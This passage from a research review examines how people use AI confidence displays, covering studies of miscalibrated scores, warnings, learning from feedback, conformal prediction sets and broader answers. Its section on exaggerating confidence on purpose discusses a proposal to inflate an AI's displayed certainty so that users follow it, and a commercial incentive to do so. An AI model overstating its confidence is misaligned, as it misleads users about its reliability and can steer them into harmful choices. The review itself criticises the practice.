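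The experiment had 200 participants in four groups. One group saw ordinary confidence scores, which were above 50% for most right answers and below 50% for most wrong ones. People in this group judged 62% of answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 86% in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 48% at first to 18% by the end. Most people can therefore learn to read a confidence score, but these participants found out after every round whether the AI had been right. The scores were also unusually informative, since an answer scored at 60% was almost always right.

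The largest benefit comes from an experiment with even more idealised confidence labels. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The advice was labelled high, medium or low confidence. When right answers were labelled high and wrong ones low, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the labels were reversed, accuracy rose by only two points.

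Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but a calibrated app would still give some wrong answers with high confidence. The 20-point gap is closer to what people might gain from a nearly perfect warning system. The two kinds of label also came with different puzzles, so part of the gap could be due to differences in difficulty.

Outside such experiments, people weigh the score against their own confidence. In *Why not both?* (2023), people who saw the model's confidence in each prediction relied on the model 9.8% more when it was confident. Across all the displays tested, the increase was 2.4%, less than a third of the effect of people's own confidence. In the staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least sure of their own, but 36% of the time when they were surest. *Three Challenges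 for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites evidence that the gap between a person's confidence and the AI's affects whether the person follows its advice.

In principle, the birdwatcher should compare the app's confidence with their own and follow the app whenever it is more likely to be right. But this requires people to be well calibrated too. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, the classifier called one melanoma benign with 64% confidence, and so did 88% of participants, who were on average 67% confident.

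### Which studies moved which outcome

Unless noted, the table compares people who saw a confidence display with those who didn't. A dash means the study did not measure the outcome or did not compare it between displays.

| Study | Stated trust | Rate of following | Telling right from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | Higher, mainly for confident answers | – | No clear change |
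| Tejeda Lemus and colleagues | – | More changes of answer with the worst classifier, fewer with the best | – | Lower with the worst classifier, higher with the best |
| Ingram and colleagues | No clear change | Almost no change | No clear change | – |
| Cao and colleagues | – | Matched confidence only with counts | No drop in wrong answers accepted | – |
| Nizri and colleagues (calibrated against raw scores) | No clear change | No clear change; closer to predictions with the extra correction | – | – |
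| Cohen and colleagues, puzzles (probabilities against other support) | No clear difference | No clear difference for right answers | Best recovery, but not clearly | No clear difference |
| Li and Steyvers (ordinary scores, early against late rounds) | – | – | Better with feedback | – |
| Fregosi and colleagues (matching against reversed labels) | – | Higher for confident answers | Better with matching labels | Larger gain with matching labels |

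Confidence displays most often changed which answers people followed. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, they improved final accuracy only with the best classifier in the study by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, and the gain was small. People's stated trust barely changed in any study that measured it.

### Numeracy

There is little direct evidence on whether people who are comfortable with probabilities make better use of them. Cao and colleagues asked participants to rate their familiarity with probability and statistics on a five-point scale. Each extra point went with about 2.3 times the odds of switching to the classifier's answer after disagreeing with it. Some of those switches were to wrong answers, so the result does not show that participants who reported more familiarity were better at choosing when to follow the classifier. The ratings may also be inaccurate, because people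 can misjudge how well they understand statistics.

The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* suggests future research on whether people with low numeracy and little experience of AI would seek little advice from it, however confident it was.

Numeracy matters for the prospect-theory correction too. In a plan for an experiment, *Does Increasing Numeracy Reduce Probability Weighting?*, Dogan notes that earlier research linked numeracy to how much people distort probabilities, though the evidence is inconclusive. If more numerate people distort them less, a single correction can't suit everyone. Someone who takes the corrected "94%" at face value would overestimate the probability by 14 points.

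Even people who understand a percentage may set different thresholds for acting on it. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) quotes comments from users who had seen a language model's confidence scores. One became very sceptical below 50%, another began checking their own memory below 45%, and a third was comfortable with anything above 40%. A fourth mostly ignored the scores and followed the AI whenever they had no idea of the answer.

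### Paid participants and real app users

The low stakes of the speed-dating experiments are a problem here too. Zhang and colleagues paid five cents for a correct prediction and took away two for a wrong one, and Nizri and colleagues list the lack of real actions as a limitation of their study. In addition, many participants were students, who may be more comfortable with percentages than the average app user.

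Imagined stakes do seem to affect people, though. Nobody's health was at risk in the study by Cao and colleagues, and participants were told that cancer was the less likely outcome, but they still called 59% of the marks cancerous before seeing the classifier's verdict. This caution makes it less likely that they were clicking at random, but it can't show how a frightened person would treat an "87% benign" verdict on their own skin.

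Several features of the experiments should have made the displays look more useful than they would be in an app. Participants often found out after each answer whether the AI had been right, which most app users don't. They saw the score beside answer after answer, and Zhang and colleagues made people wait ten seconds before they could submit a decision. Low-confidence and wrong answers were unusually common, which gave people more chances to benefit from a warning. If a display has little effect under these conditions, a percentage in small text on a phone screen is unlikely to do much better with the same kind of user and task.

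Unlike most participants, real users don't have to choose on the spot between the app's answer and their own. They can take another photo, ask someone who knows, see a doctor or leave the mushroom where it is. Cohen and colleagues suggest that probabilities could show people which answers to check more closely. The birdwatcher would have to check a field guide for the half of the birds the app is unsure about, but getting 80% of those right would raise overall accuracy to 85%, compared with 75% when they fall back on their own guesses.

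## What happens when the displayed confidence is too high or too low?

Nizri and colleagues found that people acted in almost the same way whether or not a model's scores were calibrated. But they measured the correlation between people's actions and the scores, which doesn't change if every score rises by ten points and everyone becomes equally more willing to act. Their measure could therefore miss the most worrying kind of error, where inflated scores lead people to follow wrong answers. To detect this, experimenters have to count the wrong answers that people follow.

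### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence*, using photos of New York, Chicago and San Francisco. Participants named the city in each photo, saw a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. People working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence was 60% in one, 70% in another and 80% in the third. Each group had 42 people, who practised on ten photos, filled in a questionnaire and then did 30 more photos. They never learned which answers were right.

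When the overconfident AI was wrong, people switched to its answer about 41% of the time, compared with 28% for the calibrated AI. Nine of the AI's 30 answers were wrong, so inflating the scores by ten points led each person to adopt roughly one extra wrong answer. People switched to the AI's right answers about equally often in both groups, so the inflated scores had no offsetting benefit. Scores that were too low led people to ignore more of the AI's right answers. Whether the scores were too high or too low, the AI's help improved people's accuracy less than it did with calibrated scores.

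Few participants noticed anything wrong. After the practice photos, the researchers explained the terms "overconfident", "well-calibrated" and "unconfident" and asked which one described the AI. Only about a quarter of the people with the overconfident AI chose "overconfident". Average trust in the AI's predictions was 5.0 out of 7 with the unconfident AI and 5.2 with each of the other two, so a survey about trust would not have revealed the problem.

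Participants could hardly have noticed, since they had only their own guesses to compare with the AI's answers. They would have learned little even if they had been given the right answers to the practice photos. An AI with an 80% chance of being right on each photo would still get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time. Someone would need to check about 140 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point exaggeration by the usual statistical standard.

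Users' confidence in their own answers may not protect them either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence the AI displays. An app with inflated scores could therefore make people surer of their own judgment as well as of the app's.

In the city experiment, "calibrated" meant only that the AI's average confidence equalled its accuracy. Individual scores varied by up to 15 points either side of that average and may not have matched the AI's accuracy at each confidence level. But the AI was equally accurate for all three groups, so they still differed in how its average displayed confidence compared with its accuracy.

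### Warning people about the scores

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident, well calibrated or underconfident. Participants had to stay on the page with this statement for at least ten seconds. During practice they found out whether each answer was right, and at the end of practice they saw how accurate they and the AI had been. They then did the 30 main photos without feedback, as in the first experiment.

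With the warning, most people recognised when the scores were wrong. When the AI was overconfident, they switched to 32% of its wrong answers, compared with about 41% without the warning. But they also switched to fewer of its right answers, 20% instead of 27%. Over 30 photos, that means they adopted about one fewer wrong answer and one and a half fewer right ones. Their final accuracy did not clearly change.

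The table shows the results with the warning. The figures for right answers are low partly because they include photos that people had already got right, so they had no need to switch.

| What people had learned about the AI | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right | Gain in accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its scores are too low | 32% | 20% | 7.0 points |
| Its scores are well calibrated | 29% | 27% | 12.5 points |
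| Its scores are too high | 32% | 20% | 8.0 points |

People with the underconfident AI trusted its predictions less than people with the calibrated AI did, and adopted fewer of its right answers, even though they had read that it was right more often than its scores suggested. People apparently treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the AI. Li and colleagues suggest that they judged it as they would a coworker, who can seem arrogant when overconfident and unskilled when hesitant.

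The wording of the warning may have made this worse. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 percentage points, which is twice the real gap. A warning that gave the actual gap might have done less damage. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the statement from that of the feedback, because every participant received both.

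If a developer knows that an app's confidence scores are ten points too high, correcting the scores looks better than adding a notice. With a notice, users would have to subtract the error themselves without losing trust in the answers, which these participants didn't manage to do.

### Why high confidence can pay

The logic-puzzle experiment described earlier also asked people how useful they found the AI's advice. Fregosi and colleagues gave each of the 184 participants eight puzzles with confidence labels that matched the AI's accuracy (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), seven with reversed labels and five labelled medium. Each puzzle had five possible answers. The simulated AI got half the puzzles right, well above the roughly 26% that people working alone got right in a pilot study.

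Two indices in the next table compare how often people made a mistake with how often they avoided it. A value of 1 means that both were equally common.

| Label on the AI's answer | Giving up a right answer for the AI's wrong one | Keeping a wrong answer when the AI was right | Average usefulness rating (1–4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 | 2.48 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
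| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 | 1.87 |

Most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it when the AI was right but its confidence was labeled "low". When the AI was wrong, people were more likely to abandon a right answer if its confidence was labeled "high" than if it was labeled "low".

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit the answer, but the results are also consistent with people simply following confident labels. A wrong answer labelled "high" is mismatched by definition, so the index of 0.46 for mismatched wrong answers comes from exactly the same cases as the 0.46 for confident wrong answers. Oddly, wrong answers labelled "medium" misled people less than those labelled "low", but the differences between puzzles mentioned earlier could explain this.

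In the usefulness ratings, answers labelled "high" scored 0.61 points more than those labelled "low", while answers with matching labels scored only 0.12 points more than those with reversed ones. How confident the AI appeared therefore affected its perceived usefulness about five times as much as whether that confidence was justified.

This suggests a commercial incentive to display inflated scores, though that is an inference from one experiment with logic puzzles, which did not study what developers do. A company could end up with scores that are too high without intending to deceive anyone, if it tried two displays on its users and kept the one with better ratings. Inflating the scores would also be easy, because setting the temperature below 1 raises an app's top scores without changing any of its answers.

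The risk of being found out could work against this incentive. People trusted the AI less when Li and colleagues told them its scores were inflated. But most people in the first experiment didn't notice the inflation, so a developer might keep users' trust for a long time.

### Learning to discount the scores

People can learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they find out often enough whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers tested this with the coloured-dots task described earlier, in which participants could judge the AI's answers only by its confidence. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its scores followed a different pattern in each.

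| The AI's confidence scores | Judged correctly, first ten rounds | Judged correctly, last ten rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

When the displayed confidence was too high, it was typically about 88% for right answers and 50% for wrong ones. People accepted 62% of the wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end.

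Li and Steyvers describe what people learned with a formula that converts the displayed confidence into a believed chance of being right. It uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it:

log-odds of the believed chance = b + w × log-odds of the displayed confidence

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to differences between scores. Before people had seen the AI do anything, they were somewhat too trusting. Their b was about 0.6, so they treated a score of 50% as if it meant about 65%. By the last round, b had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and w had risen to about 2.8, so people treated a score of 50% as a 13% chance of being right and a score of 80% as an 88% chance. Answers scored at 50% were almost always wrong, so people had moved in the right direction but not quite far enough.

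People can adjust to inflated scores fairly easily because a higher score still means a better answer, so they only have to be stricter about what counts as high. With reversed scores, they have to stop treating confidence as a good sign. In the last 20 rounds, 44% of people shown reversed scores still judged no more than 60% of answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. An app's confidence is unlikely to be fully reversed, but the apple-leaf classifier described earlier had slightly reversed confidence for some unfamiliar photos.

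All this learning depended on the feedback after every round, which also showed participants their score and bonus. In the formula that Li and Steyvers use for learning, b and w change after each round in proportion to the surprise:

surprise = outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) − believed chance

If users never learn whether an answer was right, there is no surprise, so b and w do not change. This is the case for many app users.

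Participants could also learn faster in the experiment than they would in most apps. They completed 50 rounds in an experiment that took about nine minutes, and the scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of answers correctly. A forager who checks an app's answers with an expert for 20 mushrooms a year would need seven years to collect the 140 answers needed to detect a ten-point exaggeration reliably, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

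Li and Steyvers consider whether developers could worry less about calibration if users can correct for miscalibration themselves. Developers could perhaps do so for an app whose users soon learn the right answer, such as a rain forecaster. The participants who named cities without feedback are a better guide to mushroom and skin apps, whose users may not soon learn the right answer.

### When users can see the mistakes themselves

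People don't need feedback if they already know the right answers. Researchers connected with the US Air Force Research Laboratory have studied this with a classifier that labels photos of cats and dogs. *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues, 2024) compared a calibrated model with one that was highly confident whether or not it was right. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models* (Meyers, Murry and colleagues) then analysed written comments from the same data collection, so the two papers aren't independent tests.

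The 130 participants each checked ten pages of 15 labelled photos, with 15 seconds per page. About three photos on each page were mislabelled. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Participants started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every photo with a wrong label. According to Meyers and colleagues, people with the calibrated model did better.

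In their comments, people with the calibrated model more often said they had used the colours to decide where to look. They mentioned checking every photo by hand about half as often as people with the overconfident model, and said more than four times as often that the model was accurate when it was confident. They also expressed trust more often and distrust less often. Strongly positive or negative opinions of the model's accuracy were about equally common in both groups, perhaps because each person saw only one model and could not compare the two.

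These comparisons are rough because the paper gives differences in percentages without the number of comments behind them, and one comment could count under several headings. The borders may also have been a better warning than calibrated scores usually are. One participant estimated that "the yellow was wrong 95% of the time". If that is close to the truth, yellow meant "almost certainly wrong", whereas in a calibrated app it could mean "somewhat less than 80% likely to be right".

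Even a perfect warning doesn't lead people to correct every mistake. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, by Harris, Capiola and colleagues, another 130 people checked pages of 15 photos, and the model put a yellow border on all five of its errors. Half the participants saw errors in which cats were labelled as dogs or the reverse, and they corrected an average of 4.57 of the five. The other half saw errors involving animals that the model had not been trained on, such as squirrels, and they corrected an average of 4.25.

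The second group made its corrections about half a second faster and said it better understood how the model worked. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the warnings made such obvious sense, but note that the difference in corrections is small and could be due to chance. Some participants ignored the warnings altogether. One noticed that only the yellow labels were wrong but wrote, "I ended up checking all the pictures anyway."

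Harris and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by the same research group. People had the least trust in inaccurate models that displayed high confidence, and did worst at the task when working with those models. When a model was accurate, its displayed confidence mattered less.

This seems to contradict the city experiment, where inflated confidence didn't reduce trust, probably because the AI's mistakes were harder to spot. Anyone can tell that a cat with a green border and the label "dog" is a mistake, but someone who is right about 65% of city photos often can't tell whether the AI is wrong. An overconfident mushroom app could therefore keep its users' trust where an overconfident pet app would quickly lose it, because most users can't spot mistakes about mushrooms.

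### The case for exaggerating on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that an AI could help people make better decisions by exaggerating its confidence, because people often make poor use of good advice.

The researchers used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions: naming the period of a painting, naming the US city in a photo, spotting sarcasm in online comments and guessing a person's income level from census data. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the AI's advice on the same scale and could then move their marker. The advice was actually the average response of earlier participants, not the output of an AI model, and its confidence scores were roughly calibrated.

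In the first round of data, people changed their response only about half the time. The researchers used this data to train a model that predicts whether someone will respond to advice and how far they will move. They then searched for the exaggeration that would produce the best final answers according to that model, using this formula for the confidence in the recommended answer:

displayed confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α × A + β)))

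A is the log-odds of the original confidence. If α = 1 and β = 0, the score doesn't change. If α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 70% becomes 86%, and a score barely above 50% becomes 73%. The recommended answer and the order of the scores stay the same.

For each task, the researchers recruited 50 new American participants and showed half of them the exaggerated scores and half the original ones. The exaggerated scores improved participants' accuracy and their confidence in the right answer on nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, they raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities. The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant across both countries combined (p = 0.009).

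A simple calculation shows when this should work. If exaggeration makes people switch to the AI's answer in an extra share of their disagreements, and these extra switches are spread evenly over right and wrong answers, then:

change in accuracy = share of all disagreements that become extra switches × (AI's accuracy − people's accuracy)

For paintings, the advice was 90% accurate and people alone were 64% accurate. If people switched to the advice in an extra fifth of the cases where they disagreed with it, their accuracy would rise by about five points. For sarcasm, where the advice was 78% accurate and people alone were 73% accurate, it would rise by only about one point. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger gains for paintings and cities, the two tasks with the largest gaps in accuracy between the advice and people.

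The formula also helps explain why inflated scores did harm in the city experiment by Li and colleagues. The AI was only five points more accurate than its users, so they had little to gain from following it more. The extra switches were also mainly to wrong answers.

Exaggerating an app's confidence lowers users' accuracy if they are more accurate than the app. Suppose a forager recognises 60% of poisonous lookalikes and the app recognises 40%. If the exaggeration led the forager to switch to the app's answer in an extra fifth of their disagreements, the forager's accuracy would fall by about four percentage points. The same app could be much more accurate than a beginner, so a single level of exaggeration can't suit both. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test experts and that the advice in their study was generally more accurate than the participants.

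Accuracy may also be the wrong goal when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that developers could choose α and β to give more harmful mistakes more weight. But developers would need to know how people respond to advice when a mistake could be dangerous, such as when deciding whether to eat a mushroom, and the study's data come from people looking at paintings and census records.

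Fregosi and colleagues object that distorted confidence can lead people to follow wrong answers and reject right ones, especially when they can't see the distortion. Their experiment doesn't directly test the proposal, because its misleading labels showed more confidence in wrong answers than in right ones, while the formula above preserves the order of the scores. Their objection about responsibility doesn't depend on that difference. If a skin app is designed to overstate its confidence and a user decides not to see a doctor as a result, it is hard to say the user made an informed choice.

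Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their altered scores can mislead users, and they call their methods "not currently suitable for practical use". The prospect-theory correction by Nizri and colleagues raises a similar problem. When they applied it to uncalibrated scores, the correction clearly strengthened the link between predictions and actions in the rain task but hardly changed it in the loan task.

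The proposal also depends on users not finding out that the confidence scores are exaggerated. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual answers and assumed that people would keep responding to the scores the same way. The dots experiment suggests that people who learn which answers were right would start to discount the exaggeration, and a developer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect. Telling users about the exaggeration could also backfire, since people who learned that an AI was overconfident rejected more of its right answers. Exaggeration would therefore work best on users who can't check the app's answers, who are also the least able to notice if a developer is using it to sell the app rather than to help them.

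## Which ways of showing uncertainty work better than a bare percentage?

An app can display a calibrated "85%" and still mislead people who don't know what the number measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about confidence displays. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the source it cited. One believed a very confident chatbot had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during an interview.

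Instead of showing a bare percentage, developers can express the same uncertainty as a count or a word, list several possible answers, give a broader answer, or not answer at all. Researchers have tested some of these options much more thoroughly than others.

### Counts of similar cases

An app could replace "80%" with "of 100 photos like this, the app named 80 correctly". This makes clear that the number describes results and that 20 people in 100 would get a wrong name. The statement is true only if the app's confidence scores are calibrated. Even then, "like this" means photos with a similar score. A user with a photo of a pale mushroom could easily take it to mean other pale mushrooms, which the app might name far less reliably.

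Cao and colleagues tested a clumsier version in the skin cancer experiment described earlier. In a typical message, people read that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar samples benign, and that 51 of those 72 really would be. The AI's benign calls would therefore be right about 71% of the time, but a hasty reader might think the figure was 51%. Even so, only this format led people to switch more often when the AI was confident.

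The counts also reduced false reassurance. When people and the classifier agreed on a wrong answer, their confidence rose 13 points on a 100-point scale if they saw no confidence score and 10 points if they saw a raw percentage, but fell 2.5 points if they saw counts. This could matter for a skin app, because someone who already thinks a mark is harmless may stop worrying once the app agrees. However, the comparison is based on only 72 decisions, and people who saw counts didn't say they understood the scores any better than people who saw percentages.

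The wider evidence on counts is inconclusive, according to *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), which compares ways of communicating uncertainty. People seem to perceive a risk as higher when it is given as a count, so "20 wrong in 100" might make a forager more careful than "80% confident" would. Whether that helps depends on how careful the forager was before.

### Where "high confidence" should begin

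Bands such as "high", "medium" and "low" are quick to read and don't suggest more precision than the scores have, but they lose some information. If "high" starts at 80%, the same word covers photos the app gets wrong one time in five and photos it gets wrong one time in a hundred, while photos scored at 79% and 80% get different words.

The right cut-off depends on what a mistake costs. Let G be the benefit of following a right answer and H the harm of following a wrong one, both compared with ignoring the app. If p is the chance that the answer is right, following it pays when:

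p × G > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently p > H / (G + H)

In an app that identifies garden birds, the harm from a wrong answer and the benefit from a right one might be about equal, so any answer more than 50% likely to be right is worth following. In a mushroom app, if eating the wrong mushroom is 999 times as bad as eating the right one is good, the cut-off is 99.9%. To be 95% confident that the app's top confidence band was that accurate, a developer would need about 3,000 test photos in it without a single mistake. The same label, such as "high", can't work for both apps, and a user who has learned what it means in one may apply that meaning in the other.

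Users can't see the cut-offs between confidence categories unless the app shows them. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* warns that people may not know the cut-offs or may misread them. Its example is the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, whose readers generally took its verbal probability categories to mean lower probabilities than the panel intended.

Warren and colleagues compared confidence bands with percentages in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots labelled the chatbot's confidence as high or low, and others displayed it as 85% or 30%. At each confidence level, some answers were right and others were wrong.

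Across all formats, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and that of low-confidence ones at 3.62. This difference is tiny, given that an answer marked 85% is, taken literally, nearly three times as likely to be right as one marked 30%. No format clearly produced a bigger difference than another. People trusted the chatbot slightly more with a high or low label than with a percentage (d = 0.13), but the experiment didn't measure whether labels helped anyone decide which answers to follow.

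When asked directly, most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. One said that "high" would not be enough for a health question and that they would want 100%. No classifier can truthfully report 100% certainty, so this user would presumably need another source whichever format the app used.

### Ranked lists with example pictures

A list of the app's best guesses helps if users can compare each guess with the thing in front of them. Example pictures make this possible for people who don't know what the guesses look like. But a list can also keep people from considering anything that isn't on it.

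In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photos each, choosing from 1,000 labels. One group had no AI help, one saw the classifier's top answer with its percentage, and one saw the top ten with percentages. The fourth group saw lists of varying length, explained below. Participants could search all the labels and see an example picture for any of them.

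People given one answer labelled 63% of the photos correctly and those given ten labelled 64%, compared with 41% for people without help. The longer list barely improved overall accuracy, but it changed how people worked. On ordinary photos, 95% of people with ten answers never chose a label from outside the list, while only 39% of those with one answer always accepted it. When people with ten answers got a hard photo wrong, the right label was on their list about 80% of the time.

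About 14% of participants mentioned that the example pictures helped. Every group could see the pictures, so the experiment can't show how much they improved accuracy. They probably matter more for mushrooms or rashes than for the everyday objects in many of these photos, but they could also mislead users there, because species that look alike in real life will also look alike in the pictures.

### How to build a prediction set

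A ranked list of fixed length is too long when the classifier's confidence is high and may be too short when it is low. A prediction set varies in length and is built to contain the right label at a chosen rate, usually by a method called conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) describes the simplest form of the method, which has three steps.

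1. **Score the calibration photos.** Take some labelled photos that the classifier didn't train on. For each one, find the confidence that the classifier gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. A high score means the classifier gave the right answer little support.
2. **Find the cut-off.** Choose an error rate α, such as 0.10. With n calibration photos, calculate (n + 1) × (1 − α), round up, and take the score at that position, counting from the lowest.
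3. **List every label that passes.** For a new photo, subtract the confidence in each label from 1, and list all the labels whose result is no higher than the cut-off.

Suppose the developers of the three-species mushroom app have 19 calibration photos, so the position is 20 × 0.90 = 18. If the four highest scores are 0.61, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, the 18th is 0.80. The app therefore lists every species with a confidence of at least 20%.

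| New photo | Field mushroom | Horse mushroom | Death cap | What the app lists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 84% | 11% | 4% | Field mushroom |
| Pale, in bad light | 55% | 10% | 35% | Field mushroom, death cap |
| Blurred | 42% | 30% | 28% | All three |

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new photo comes from the same source as the 19 others, the score of its correct label is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places when all the scores are put in order. In 18 of those 20 places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the correct label makes the list. In general:

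Pr(the list contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated. A poor classifier simply produces longer lists.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over photos and over the possible sets of calibration photos, not the chance that one particular list is right. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that even researchers sometimes describe these lists as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, which the usual method doesn't provide.

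The overall rate at which the lists contain the right species can hide a dangerous weakness, just as an average accuracy figure can. Suppose nine photos in ten show common species and one in ten shows a poisonous lookalike. If the lists contain the right species for 96% of the common ones and 36% of the lookalikes, the overall rate is 90%, which meets the app's target. In the table above, the app leaves the death cap off the first list because it gives that species only 4% confidence. Other versions of the method keep the rate close to its target within chosen groups, but they need more labelled photos.

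The calibration photos and the users' photos must also be exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from the photos which set they came from. New phones, a new season or a new country can break this condition. A mushroom from a species the app doesn't cover can break it too, because no list the app produces can then contain the right name. With few calibration photos, the share of users' lists that contain the right name can differ noticeably from 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that the typical gap shrinks with the square root of the number of calibration photos, so halving it takes four times as many.

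A bare list also doesn't show which entry is most likely, so people have to pick one themselves or find a way to act without picking. Hullman and colleagues cite work showing that prediction sets are ideal for cautious people who want the best outcome in the worst case. A forager following that rule would leave the mushroom alone if any species on the list were poisonous. For someone trying to name a bird, the worst case hardly matters, so the most likely name is more useful than a list.

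### What people did with prediction sets

Cresswell and colleagues tested whether the varying length of prediction sets helps. They gave 450 people one of three tasks: recognising objects in a photo shown for 0.22 seconds, naming the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. In each task, one group worked alone, one saw the AI's three best answers, and one saw prediction sets. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, and people learned the right answer after every trial.

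People did better with prediction sets than with lists of three in all three tasks (d between 0.4 and 0.7). In the emotion task, they got 59.1% right with prediction sets and 55.4% with lists of three. The benefit came mainly from sets with just one label, which left people nothing to choose between. When a less efficient method increased the average set size from 2.49 labels to 2.77, people's accuracy fell to 56.9%.

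However, people would have done better in the emotion task by always following the AI's top answer, which was right 67.2% of the time. The same was true of the task with names. People couldn't do this because the lists didn't show which answer the AI ranked first. Cresswell and colleagues left out the order and the confidence scores to isolate the effect of list length, but an app has no reason to hide them. People also did worse with the lists than alone on some objects that the AI was bad at recognising, such as bandages and batteries.

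The image-labelling experiment by Zhang and colleagues compared prediction sets with a single answer plus a percentage, which is closer to the choice developers actually face. It also included photos distorted by blur, snow or frost, which had a different mix of difficulty. The table shows the share of photos that people labelled correctly in four of the conditions.

| Photos | No AI help | Top answer with percentage | Top ten with percentages | Prediction set |
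| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets (8 labels on average) | Similar to top answer | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | – | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, shorter sets (30 labels) | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, longer sets (91 labels) | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Prediction sets were worst when the classifier's top answer was right, because they gave people more chances to pick something else. They did best on hard photos, where the top answer was usually wrong. But on hard ordinary photos, people's accuracy with the sets fell from 74.2% to 52.8% when the lists averaged about 50 labels. Each hard row in the table is based on only ten photos. The top-ten lists also showed percentages and the sets didn't, so those columns differ in more than list length.

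A list of 30 species would also be hard to use on a phone. Participants in this experiment had a large screen, and the 25 cents they earned for each correct label gave them a reason to read the whole list.

People may like prediction sets even when the sets don't make them more accurate. In *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022) showed people 18 small images with either the model's top answer or a prediction set. Those who saw sets trusted the model more and found it more useful, but the two groups were about equally accurate. With only 15 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference in accuracy.

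### A broader name

When an app can't tell two species apart, it can name the group that contains both. Field mushrooms and horse mushrooms belong to the genus *Agaricus*, while the death cap is an *Amanita*. If the app's confidence is 50% for the field mushroom, 45% for the horse mushroom and 5% for the death cap, it can add the first two scores and display "*Agaricus*, 95%". The genus is more likely to be right than either species name, and showing it doesn't imply that the app has identified the species.

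Users may treat a broad answer, such as a genus, as if it settled what they wanted to know. The genus *Agaricus* includes good edible mushrooms and also the yellow stainer, which makes people ill. Knowing the genus is useful to someone keeping a list of finds, but not to someone deciding whether to eat one. For that decision, it would be more useful to group mushrooms as "edible" or "poisonous or unsure", and these groups often don't match the biological ones.

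The evidence on giving broader answers, such as a group instead of a species, is indirect. Zhang and colleagues measured how far each wrong label was from the right one in a tree of categories. On some hard photos, people who saw the classifier's top answer were no more accurate than people without help, but their answers were closer to the right one. So even a wrong species name can help people get closer to the right group. An app that named only the group might give the same help without showing a wrong species, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

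### No answer at all

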